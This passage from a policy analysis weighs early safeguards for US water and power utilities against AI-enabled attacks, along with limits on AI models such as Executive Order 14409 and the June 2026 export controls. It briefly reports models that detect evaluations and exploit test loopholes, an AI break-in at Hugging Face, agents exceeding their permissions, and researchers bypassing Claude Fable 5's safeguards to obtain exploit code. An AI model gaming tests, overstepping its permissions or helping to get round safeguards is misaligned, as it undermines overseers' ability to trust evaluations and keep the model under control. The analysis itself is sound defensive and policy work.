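Hackers, unlike utilities, don't need a regulator's approval, a safety case or a budget vote, and they can accept a tool that fails nine times out of ten if trying again takes almost no time or money. The attacker in Monterrey let AI do most of the technical work while utilities elsewhere were still writing policies for chatbots. Utilities' caution also slows their adoption of AI for defence. The prediction that AI will be adopted slowly is therefore least reliable for deliberate attacks, which are the most important danger here.

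Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack failed at an ordinary login, which is the kind of defence they favour. The exploitation figures for early 2026 also support their view, since attackers were known to have used very few of the flaws researchers had found with AI.

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to interpret. Critics of early regulation expect people to keep control of AI through familiar engineering, such as narrow permissions, monitoring, and devices that stop a system when something goes wrong. OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, failed to do this well enough in July. It responded by improving its isolation and monitoring, so the incident is stronger evidence against the critics' confidence in these controls than against their advice to use them.

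METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic casts doubt on the idea that there are decades to prepare, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that faster research doesn't mean faster adoption.

Their advice supports acting early on infrastructure. They recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI. Separate control networks, backups and manual operation fit the same approach. Resilience also takes time to build, as with the water tower that kept Braham, Minnesota, supplied, which had to be in place long before the attack.

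### Evidence before rules

Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors argued in the journal *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence. They wanted governments to look at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could do without it. By that measure, a model that suggests trying a default password adds little, but one that finds an unknown flaw in a well-protected system may add a lot. They also wanted policy to produce evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose their safety practices and protecting independent researchers from legal threats.

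*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had warned earlier that year that demands for evidence can become a reason for delay. The paper accepts that evidence is indispensable, but argues that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more research to delay regulation.

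The comparison with tobacco shows that the demand for more evidence can be abused, but not that everyone who makes it is stalling. By the 1960s there was a great deal of evidence that smoking causes cancer, while the evidence that AI could cause a regional blackout is still thin.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for regulation that would help people identify and study AI risks, and several resemble what Bommasani's group wanted. Bommasani and Casper then both served in the writing group for the second *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no specific policy recommendations. It is meant to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma, so that they can act in proportion to how severe and likely the risks are.

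Waiting doesn't always improve the evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that postpones a decision for two years may have more test results by then but less reason to trust them.

A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk of a rare one is low. Ruling out a 2% yearly chance of an AI-caused regional blackout with 95% confidence would take about 148 years without one, since 0.98 raised to the power of 148 is about 0.05. That calculation also assumes the risk stays constant, and AI models are changing much too fast for that. Small incidents are more informative, because the United States has so many water systems that a year of honest reports would reveal a lot about which weaknesses attackers use.

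People who want evidence before regulation therefore have a particularly strong reason to want the pending US incident-reporting rule in force.

Events in Washington also show what can happen when a government waits for evidence without deciding how it will respond. The Trump administration had favoured limited intervention until evidence showed existing law was inadequate, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Major companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of US infrastructure, and officials became interested in restrictions, according to a later Lawfare article. An executive order in early June created a voluntary process for sharing models before release, but the administration changed course less than two weeks later.

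That month officials also imposed global export controls on frontier models, with "about 90 minutes' notice" according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. A government that disliked regulation had acted because of a warning based on early access to a model, rather than a disaster. But fear of regulating too early can lead to hasty rules, and because the government had not decided beforehand which findings would justify which limits, companies had almost no time to prepare.

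### Losing the lead to China

The argument about China affected American policy in May 2026. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, phoned President Trump on the morning Trump was due to sign the executive order. According to Lawfare, Sacks reportedly raised the industry's concern that a voluntary review could harden into licensing, slow American developers and hand China the lead. Trump had used similar reasoning in January 2025 when he cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). Ball complains in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary review has already become licensing in practice.

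China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, it has also required them to label AI-generated content. Despite these rules, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leading American models. However, the rules mainly cover the content AI produces, not whether it can hack a power company, and they exempt models that companies don't offer to the public. China's experience shows that developers can progress quickly under an approval system, but it is weak evidence of how much thorough tests for dangerous capabilities would slow them down.

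How much a rule shrinks the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If each finished model has to wait 30 days before release, the lead falls to five months and stays there, as long as developers keep working on the next model during the wait. A rule that made development itself 10% slower would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year, and the lead would be gone in five years if China kept up its pace. Waiting to release a model also slows development somewhat, because companies earn money and learn from their customers after release. Even so, a short test before release would reduce the lead much less than a limit on training.

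Legal scholars disagree about how much regulation harms innovation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the urge to legislate usually goes beyond what is justified. Anu Bradford argued in 2024 that digital regulation and innovation are a false choice, and attributed Europe's weakness in technology more to its fragmented market, scarce investment capital and harsh bankruptcy laws than to regulation. If she is right, removing safety rules would help innovation less than their opponents expect.

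This argument has little to do with operator protections. A town that disconnects its pump controllers from the internet doesn't delay any AI model. The argument would apply to a rule that kept utilities from using helpful AI or held up power connections for data centres, but not to passwords, backups or separate networks.

China's rules for protecting critical infrastructure are, on paper, stricter than those of the United States. Since 2021, China has required operators of critical information infrastructure to maintain a dedicated security team and assess their risks at least once a year. Since November 2025, they have also had to report major incidents within an hour, while the pending American rule would allow 72 hours. Outsiders can't easily tell how well Chinese operators comply. But a legislator worried about China has good reason to protect American utilities early, since Volt Typhoon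 has already been inside some of their networks and a six-month lead in AI would not remove it.

### Controls that last and burdens on small organisations

Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. In November 1979, President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the declaration in 2025. In a milder example from infrastructure, the TSA was still renewing its temporary pipeline directives in 2025, while its permanent rule remained a proposal.

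The pipeline case is less alarming than it sounds, because the threat to pipelines had not ended and the TSA had revised its requirements after complaints. But companies spent years under rules that had skipped the usual public consultation. An expiry date helps only if renewal takes some effort, such as a legislative vote. Legislators can set limits more carefully if they write the powers before a crisis, since few people will insist on limits during a blackout.

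Dean Ball's version of this argument is useful because he takes both dangers seriously. He was the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, which gives him a financial interest in how governments treat AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that his main worry was getting locked into a bad arrangement that brings about the outcome people were trying to avoid. But he also argues that society should build its safeguards at the frontier, where surprising capabilities are likely to appear first.

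Ball opposed California's SB 1047, which would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a sufficiently large model. They would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut the model down. The bill aimed to prevent harms including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whatever their use, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. But he agreed with the bill's author that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

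A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers but doesn't require approval before a model is released. Ball supported it, partly because the abilities of newer models had impressed him.

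California is probably the best example of waiting having worked. A year after Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, the state got a narrower law, SB 53, that some former opponents accepted, and no catastrophe happened in the meantime. It helped that Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after the veto. Bommasani was among the lead writers of their report, and SB 53 followed several of its recommendations. But the law does little for utilities directly. It places no duties on them and covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so a boil-water notice in one town is far below its threshold.

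The revenue limit responds to the complaint about small firms. AEI objects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of pre-release checks much more easily than a start-up can, and notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Ball adds that a fixed threshold for models covers more small developers as the frontier advances. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses.

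SB 53 exempts small developers, but Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, something that costs $100 million now would cost $1 million in two years, which a company far below the law's revenue limit could afford. A law like this therefore gives a government an early look at new dangers but can't contain them for long.

Small utilities have a similar problem with fixed costs. New York estimates that an inventory of computers and controllers costs up to $25,000, or $5 per resident in a town of 5,000. A supplier to 500,000 people would spend 27 cents per resident even at the top estimate of $135,000. Federal law already exempts water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer from regular risk assessments, but hackers have attacked Braham, which has fewer than 2,000 people. Since small utilities often have the weakest defences,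 the unequal burden is a better argument for paying their costs or giving them simpler duties than for exempting them.

### What each argument counts against

| Argument for waiting | Operator protections | Model limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules aim at the wrong thing | Hardly affected, because the main weaknesses are old and well known | Counts against fixed definitions that are hard to revise |
| Society can adapt | Supports them | Counts against restricting access |
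| Evidence should come first | Counts against costly projects that only future AI would justify | Counts strongly against a halt, weakly against testing and reporting |
| China would take the lead | Hardly affected | Counts against long delays and slower development |
| Controls last and burden small organisations | Counts against unfunded requirements | Counts against powers without an expiry date and thresholds that catch small firms |

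None of the five arguments counts against all early safeguards. The demand for evidence comes closest, but there is already plenty of evidence for disconnecting exposed controllers, and reporting rules are a way to gather more. For expensive projects, the demand for evidence overlaps with the argument from option value.

The arguments about China and about adapting to AI instead of restricting it apply almost entirely to limits on AI models. Both are much stronger against a halt in development than against a month of testing. A shared rule would protect careful American companies from careless American rivals, which are the danger in models of AI races, but it would not bind developers in China.

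The remaining objections are mostly about how a law is designed. A law can define what it covers by what a system does, impose duties only once the standards are ready, expire unless legislators renew it, and pay small utilities for the work it requires. Europe's definition was largely right for infrastructure, but its timing was wrong. Even a well-drafted limit on models may fail because someone else releases an equally capable one.

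## Choosing protections for infrastructure operators

An operator with a limited budget should start with cheap measures that help under any forecast, such as taking pump controllers off the internet. It should buy expensive ones, such as a separate control network for every pumping station, only as far as the local danger justifies them.

The table lists the main measures in roughly that order. "Attack" means an attack by a person using AI, "agent" means an AI agent that exceeds its permissions, and "failure" means a fault in AI that the utility itself has installed.

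| Measure | Burden | Protects against | How it fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the internet and replace default passwords | A few days of staff time | Attack, agent | A contractor adds a new modem | Scan from outside and inspect the sites |
| Keep offline backups | Storage, a spare controller, staff time | All three | The copy is old, incomplete or corrupt | Rebuild a controller from it |
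| Practise manual operation | Overtime and training | All three | Too few people know how | Run the plant by hand for a full shift |
| Limit the utility's own AI | Slower decisions | Agent, failure | Staff approve without checking | Mix false recommendations with real ones |
| Install updates faster | Testing and planned outages | Attack, agent | An update stops the plant | Try it on a spare controller first |
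| Prepare to isolate the control systems | Months of work and new equipment | Attack, agent | Someone forgot a link or a shared service | Cut every link at once |
| Monitor the control network continuously | Yearly fees and trained staff | All three | Nobody acts on the alerts | Make a harmless unauthorised change and time the response |

### Connections, backups and people

CISA has offered water utilities free scans for exposed equipment. These scans cover only the internet addresses the utility provides, so they will miss a cellular modem that a contractor installed without telling anyone. Somebody also has to visit each site and look inside the cabinets.

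A backup on the office network is of little use if an intruder can delete or alter it, so the utility also needs an offline copy. For a controller, that copy needs to include the program, the network settings, and the version of the engineering software that can load them. An intruder may go unnoticed for months, so the newest copy may already contain the intruder's changes. Keeping several older copies lets the utility restore an earlier version.

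Manual operation depends on people who know how. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if employers assume permanent automation is imminent. A utility that stops hiring apprentices because it expects AI to run the plant may have nobody to take over if the AI fails or comes late. Price's warning is a forecast, and utilities have so far adopted frontier AI slowly, but replacing an experienced operator takes years.

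### Planning for broken links and intruders inside

On 5 May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare infrastructure operators for attacks during an international conflict. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) explains the initiative's two planning assumptions. Operators should expect phone lines, internet connections and suppliers to be unreliable, and they should expect attackers to already have some access to their operational technology.

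These assumptions rule out two common emergency plans. A utility can't count on its supplier to log in and repair the controllers, because the connection may be down or the supplier may be compromised too. Itron, whose technology serves utilities in more than 100 countries, disclosed this year that intruders had reached its internal systems. The utility also can't rely on a stronger firewall, because it does little to stop an intruder who is already inside the network.

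The second assumption, that a foreign hacker is in the pump controls, is probably false for most small towns on any given day, and CISA does not claim that it is true of every town. But planning for it costs little extra, since the ability to rebuild a controller also helps after a flood, a hardware fault or a bad update.

CI Fortify asks operators to have two abilities, isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting from business networks and outside companies while continuing to provide essential services, for weeks or months if necessary. Recovery means replacing compromised equipment or switching to manual operation. The American Hospital Association (2026) told its members that isolation could let essential services continue during an emergency instead of shutting down completely. Colonial Pipeline might have kept pumping fuel during the 2021 attack if it had had a tested way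 to isolate its controls.

### From a map of connections to an isolation plan

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published the detailed instructions with CISA, the FBI and other partners on 28 July, one day after the attacks on American water utilities began. Operators first identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the critical service. They then identify the customers who can't do without it, such as a hospital or a military base, and decide how much water or power those customers need each day. After that, they group the systems by how critical and how exposed to threats they are.

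The operator next maps every connection to those systems, including links to the office, suppliers, cloud services, neighbouring utilities and the internet. For each link, the operator records who owns it, what information it carries, and how long the plant can run without it. The map also has to show each link's route, because a private link may cross a phone company's network or a radio channel.

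Operators then choose where to separate the networks. Physical separation means that the control systems share no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect and keep working. A disconnected plant may be unable to keep working if its operators' screens check passwords on an office server or its clocks take the time from the internet. The Centre lists logins, clocks, storage and backups among the services that plants often share with the office. The plant needs a local replacement for each one it depends on.

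Operators can divide a network more cheaply by configuring shared switches to keep two groups of devices apart. An intruder who takes over a switch can undo this separation, and the Centre accepts it only as a temporary measure. CISA (2026) likewise calls physical isolation the most effective solution for the risk, but offers interim steps to operators who can't achieve it.

Complete physical isolation may be impossible for a utility whose pumping stations are many miles apart. If it has to use a phone company's lines, it should treat them as hostile, encrypt the traffic with dedicated devices and plan for the lines to fail.

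An operator doesn't have to disconnect everything at the first sign of trouble. The Centre gives an example of a plan in five stages for a fictitious electricity transmission company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between the control systems and other networks.
4. Cut the less important connections to other companies' control systems.
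5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The early stages mostly cause inconvenience, so a company can take them on weak evidence, such as an attack on a neighbour. The last stage can interrupt coordination with other grid operators, so it needs a stronger reason. The company should choose the trigger for each stage in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep a convenient link open. It should also keep a printed copy of the plan, because staff may be unable to open the electronic one during an attack.

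The Centre recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one at a time may miss a dependency. If staff disconnect the pumps on Monday and the treatment plant on Tuesday, each may work only because the other is still online. After disconnecting the systems, staff should send test messages from both sides to check that nothing gets through, and repeat the check for as long as the isolation lasts.

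### What isolation also blocks

Closing a plant's outside connection keeps out suppliers as well as hackers. Suppliers can't diagnose faults remotely, security updates stop arriving, and an outside monitoring company can't monitor the plant. Staff may have to bring in files on memory sticks, which can carry malicious software, and the machine that checks the sticks may also be missing updates.

Some operators can keep useful information flowing through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Engineers at head office could then see the water pressure but not change it. However, many industrial programs wait for a reply to each message and may stop working when the diode blocks it.

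Isolation also doesn't remove malicious code that is already inside. If an intruder has left a program set to stop the pumps at a certain time, it may run even after the network is disconnected. Staff still have to monitor the isolated network and be ready to rebuild controllers.

In a widespread crisis, many utilities would want the same engineers, fuel and treatment chemicals. The Centre therefore advises operators to check whether their contracts give them priority. But a supplier that has promised priority to 200 utilities can't keep all those promises in the same week, so holding some stock and training local staff is safer.

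### Limits on AI inside operations

Isolation would also cut off any AI model that runs in a supplier's data centre. If the plant can't run without that model, the utility can't isolate it. The utility can run the model on its own computers, but it is simpler to make sure staff can do the same work without AI.

Limiting the AI's authority is the main protection while it is connected. Thapa and colleagues recommend a bounded deployment that includes "mediated tool access", meaning that the AI reaches equipment only through an intermediary. For example, the AI might have no password for the pump controller and instead send requests to an ordinary program with fixed limits. The program could accept pump speeds between 40% and 80%, allow one change every ten minutes, and refuse everything else, however persuasive the request.

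Reversible actions are safer to delegate to AI. An operator can undo a small change in pump speed, but can't recover water that has already left the plant with too much chlorine. A utility might therefore let AI adjust pump speed within limits, require a person to approve any change to the chlorine dose, and never let AI disable an alarm.

Human approval needs testing as well. Suppose managers mix 20 false recommendations with real ones and operators reject 14 of them. If the AI makes 10,000 recommendations a year and one in 1,000 is harmful, operators with the same 70% rejection rate would approve about three harmful ones a year. Fewer recommendations or stricter automatic limits would probably help more than telling tired operators to concentrate.

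One of the survey's criteria for judging such systems is the time between detecting a problem and containing it. A supervisor who needs five minutes to notice and stop a faulty command can prevent a tank overflow that takes 40 minutes to develop, but not a pressure surge that breaks a pipe in seconds. For fast processes, the limit has to be built into the equipment, such as a relief valve or a separate safety system.

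A utility also needs to know where it depends on AI. Thapa and colleagues call for a list of each AI system's components. It should cover the models, data sources, cloud providers and update channels, including those inside products the utility didn't buy as AI. The utility can then check whether its fault-detection tool and its backup tool rely on the same model. Suppliers should also have to announce when they change a model, because earlier tests may not apply to the new one.

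NASCUS's *CISA and Partners Release Guidance on Adopting Agentic AI Services* summarises advice on AI agents from CISA and its partners, including strong identity management and continuous monitoring. In practice, an agent should have its own account, so that logs show whether a person or the agent changed a setting and staff can disable the agent without locking themselves out.

Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their control systems. Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring. Setting up monitoring before adopting AI still makes sense, because a utility that doesn't record changes to its controllers can't tell whether an AI agent made a bad one.

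Pendleton and colleagues want their remedies adopted now, before dependence on AI becomes too costly to reverse. They believe current investment is strong enough to cover the extra cost of resilience. The best time for a utility to act is before it signs a contract, when it can insist on an off switch, a copy of its own data and the right to keep its old controls. Adding these later may be expensive. Running one shift a month without the AI would show whether staff can still manage.

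### Faster repair and the federal clearinghouse

AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws. Equipment makers will probably benefit more than small utilities, because they can change the software. A town that asks a model to examine its controllers may only get a long list of flaws it can't fix. The model might be more useful for checking a firewall's settings or comparing a controller's program with an old backup. The utility should do this on a protected system, since a map of its network would be as useful to an attacker.

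The executive order of June 2026 created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the government launched on 14 July. It is supposed to collect reports of software flaws, confirm the flaws are real, remove duplicates, and get fixes to the organisations that need them most urgently. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War jointly run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them.

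There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that its value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that the university centre that handles the reports had too few analysts and that its database of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Other experts questioned why the Treasury was in charge of work that Congress had given to CISA. In October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

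Moussouris also saw value in a clearinghouse that checks reports and passes fixes to everyone affected. Infrastructure operators often don't know how a flaw in a widely used component affects their own equipment. The government could tell them, and suggest another protection if they can't install an update. Ranking the flaws could save a lot of work. In early 2026, the number of flaws attackers were known to exploit was only about 1.4% of the number researchers published. At that rate, a plant with 200 known flaws might need to treat about three as urgent, if someone could identify which ones.

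CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm also warned that a 2015 law protecting companies that share threat information would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Utilities should check what protection they have before submitting reports. They still have to report actual attacks through the usual channels, because Gold Eagle handles only flaws.

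### What a hasty update can cost

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

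However, the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching. Organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and a faulty patch can stop the system it was supposed to protect. The director's explanation covers only the NSA's outage, so it doesn't show that patching grounded the flights. But if an agency with the NSA's expertise can cause an outage this way, a water utility with one part-time technician can too.

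A utility can compare the two risks. Installing an update without testing it first is better when

p × L > (u − t) × D

Here p is the chance that attackers will use the flaw while the utility tests the update, and L is the loss from such an attack. The chance that the update stops the plant is u without testing and t after testing, and D is the loss from that stoppage. Suppose L is $3.5 million, D is $500,000, and testing for two weeks lowers the chance of a stoppage from 2% to 0.5%. The right side is $7,500, so the utility should test first unless p is above about 0.2%.

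If hackers are already using the flaw against similar plants, p might be 2%, and waiting would cost $70,000 on average. But the utility could instead disconnect the controller for two weeks and send someone to check the pump every day. This would cost $3,000 in overtime, less than installing the update immediately or leaving the controller exposed. A plant that can isolate equipment therefore has time to test its updates.

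### Five measures for a town of 5,000

Suppose a town's water utility can spend $20,000 a year on security. Without any protection, the town has a 4% chance each year of losing water for a week, which would cost it $3.5 million. The average yearly loss is therefore $140,000. The figures in the table are invented. Each measure prevents a share of the loss that remains after the measures above it.

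| Measure | Yearly cost | Share prevented | Yearly saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close internet connections and replace passwords | $4,000 | 50% | $70,000 | $17.50 |
| Keep offline backups and practise rebuilding | $6,000 | 20% | $14,000 | $2.33 |
| Train for manual operation and hold an isolation drill | $10,000 | 30% | $16,800 | $1.68 |
| Build a separate control network | $25,000 | 40% | $15,700 | $0.63 |
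| Pay for continuous monitoring | $30,000 | 15% | $3,500 | $0.12 |

The utility can afford the first three measures, which are the only ones that save more than they cost. The control network costs $25,000 and would save $56,000 a year if it were the only measure, but it saves only $15,700 once the cheaper ones are in place. It would be worth buying if the chance of a week without water, before any measures, were above about 6.4%.

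Monitoring comes last because this town has nobody to respond to an alert at night. A large utility with a permanent control room would benefit much more from it.

The plant in the example has one cable to the office and one modem, so staff can isolate it by unplugging both. The utility normally supplies 500,000 gallons a day and has decided that its essential customers need 300,000. It passes the drill only if it meets all of these conditions:

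- Staff disconnect every outside link within an hour, using only the printed plan.
- Test messages from both sides of the break fail to get through.
- The plant supplies at least 300,000 gallons a day for 48 hours, with safe chlorine levels and a pressure of at least 20 pounds per square inch.
- The water tower is as full at the end as it was at the start.
- Staff rebuild one controller from the offline backup within four hours, without calling the supplier.

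The condition about the tower matters because a full tower can supply a small town for two days with no pump working, so the utility could otherwise pass a 48-hour drill without showing that it can pump water. Staff should keep the automatic controls ready and end the drill early if pressure gets close to the minimum.

Two days is much shorter than the weeks or months that CISA has in mind. The utility can estimate the rest from its stocks and staff. If it has chlorine for 30 days but generator fuel for four, it can last only four days in a power cut. Manual operation with two people on each 12-hour shift takes 28 person-shifts a week, so five trained people would each work about 67 hours. They might manage that for a week or two but not for months. The town could train retired operators or agree to share staff with a neighbour, though the neighbour may need its own people in the same emergency.

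### Who pays

Suppose the utility bears only 20% of the loss from a week without water, and residents and businesses bear the rest. The backups would then save the utility $2,800 a year and cost $6,000. Training and drills would save it $3,360 and cost $10,000. A manager who considered only the utility's accounts would buy only the first measure, although the town as a whole gains from all three. A town council may take its residents' losses into account, but it still has to raise the $16,000 a year for the other two measures through taxes or water bills.

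Guidance such as CI Fortify is the quickest and cheapest option for the government. It helps utilities that have staff and money but don't know what to do first. CI Fortify isn't binding, but Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to compare an operator's conduct with it after an incident. That may worry a large power company more than a village utility that can't afford a lawyer or an engineer.

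Grants address the shortage of money, but they have to be large to reach everyone. In 2021 Congress authorised $1 billion over four years for cybersecurity in state and local government. Divided equally among the roughly 50,000 community water systems, it would have given each $20,000, enough for one year of the first three measures in the example. States can also lend utilities money from a federal drinking-water fund created in 1996, but customers eventually repay the loans. A one-off grant suits equipment better than drills and training, which cost money every year.

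Sharing staff may be cheaper. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year and serves 20 towns, each town pays $7,500. In August, California announced a programme to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure. However, an intruder who steals a shared team's passwords may be able to enter all 20 plants, so each town should have its own passwords and be able to cut off the team's access.

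Binding rules cover utilities that ignore advice, but they take years to write, and a small utility without enough staff may document compliance without making the required changes. A rule that requires a result, such as supplying essential customers for two days without outside connections, may last longer than one that names particular equipment. TSA's detailed pipeline requirements, for example, lasted only a year.

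The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on discussions with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-assisted defence and resilience. The coalition's members include companies that sell industrial security and would gain from more spending on it. The Institute for Security and Technology is focusing on operators that have few security resources and whose services protect lives. It will present its recommendations on 9 December, according to its *100 Days Later* (2026).

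Legislators could require small utilities to adopt the cheapest protections immediately, such as changing passwords, which even a poor town can afford. They could also pay for training and drills, and hold back part of each grant until the utility passes its drill. A utility that fails should still get money to fix what went wrong, because otherwise managers will have a reason to make the drill too easy.

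## Choosing limits on AI models

Limits on AI models protect infrastructure mainly by giving defenders time. If the makers of industrial software get a capable model before hackers do, they can find and fix some of the flaws it would reveal.

Suppose a new model can find a flaw in a remote-access program that both offices and plants use. The supplier uses the model to find and fix the flaw in 20 days. An office installs the fix 7 days later, and a plant installs it 180 days later. If everyone gets the model on the same day and attackers exploit the flaw at once, the office is exposed for 27 days and the plant for 200. If the supplier gets the model 30 days before the attackers, the office is never exposed, but the plant is exposed for 170 days. In practice the head start would help less, because attackers could use older models to study the fix once the supplier published it.

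A month's delay therefore helps software companies much more than plants. Plant operators can still take quick measures in that month, such as cutting remote access, if someone tells them what is coming.

| Limit | Gain for infrastructure | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Earlier warning of a dangerous ability | A short delay | A developer declines to take part |
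| Staged access | Time for defenders to fix flaws | Other customers wait, including small defenders | An equally capable model is already public |
| Mandatory review | The same warning from every large developer | Longer delays and more power for officials | Nobody has defined a dangerous result |
| Emergency withdrawal | A quick end to misuse of a closed model | Users suddenly lose a tool they rely on | The weights are already public |
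| Halt to development | No more capable models from developers who obey | The lost benefits of better AI | Developers elsewhere continue |

Mandatory review has some support within the industry. Anthropic has proposed government testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, but hardly any of the necessary institutions exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a separate proposal from OpenAI and found that it included little detail on measurement methods, thresholds or assessors, although everything else depended on them. Europe had a similar problem because the AI Act's duties were due to apply before the technical standards were ready.

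### The terms of Executive Order 14409

The US government chose voluntary testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing an order on the same subject. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models".

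The agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers in the same 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it, and help choose "trusted partners" to get early access. One stated purpose of early access is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

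Under the order, the government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to the other trusted partners. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, which would be better for utilities. Defenders outside the government don't have the model during that period. Their head start comes afterwards, and the order doesn't set its length, so a developer could release the model to everyone else one day after giving it to partners.

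The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials therefore can't cite that section as their authority to require a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it for defensive security work.

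On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same task on eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and considered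 them extraordinarily strong.

The administration was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. Officials may also have feared that a minor bypass would lead to a more serious one.

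On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted all the controls four days later, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless programming work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again.

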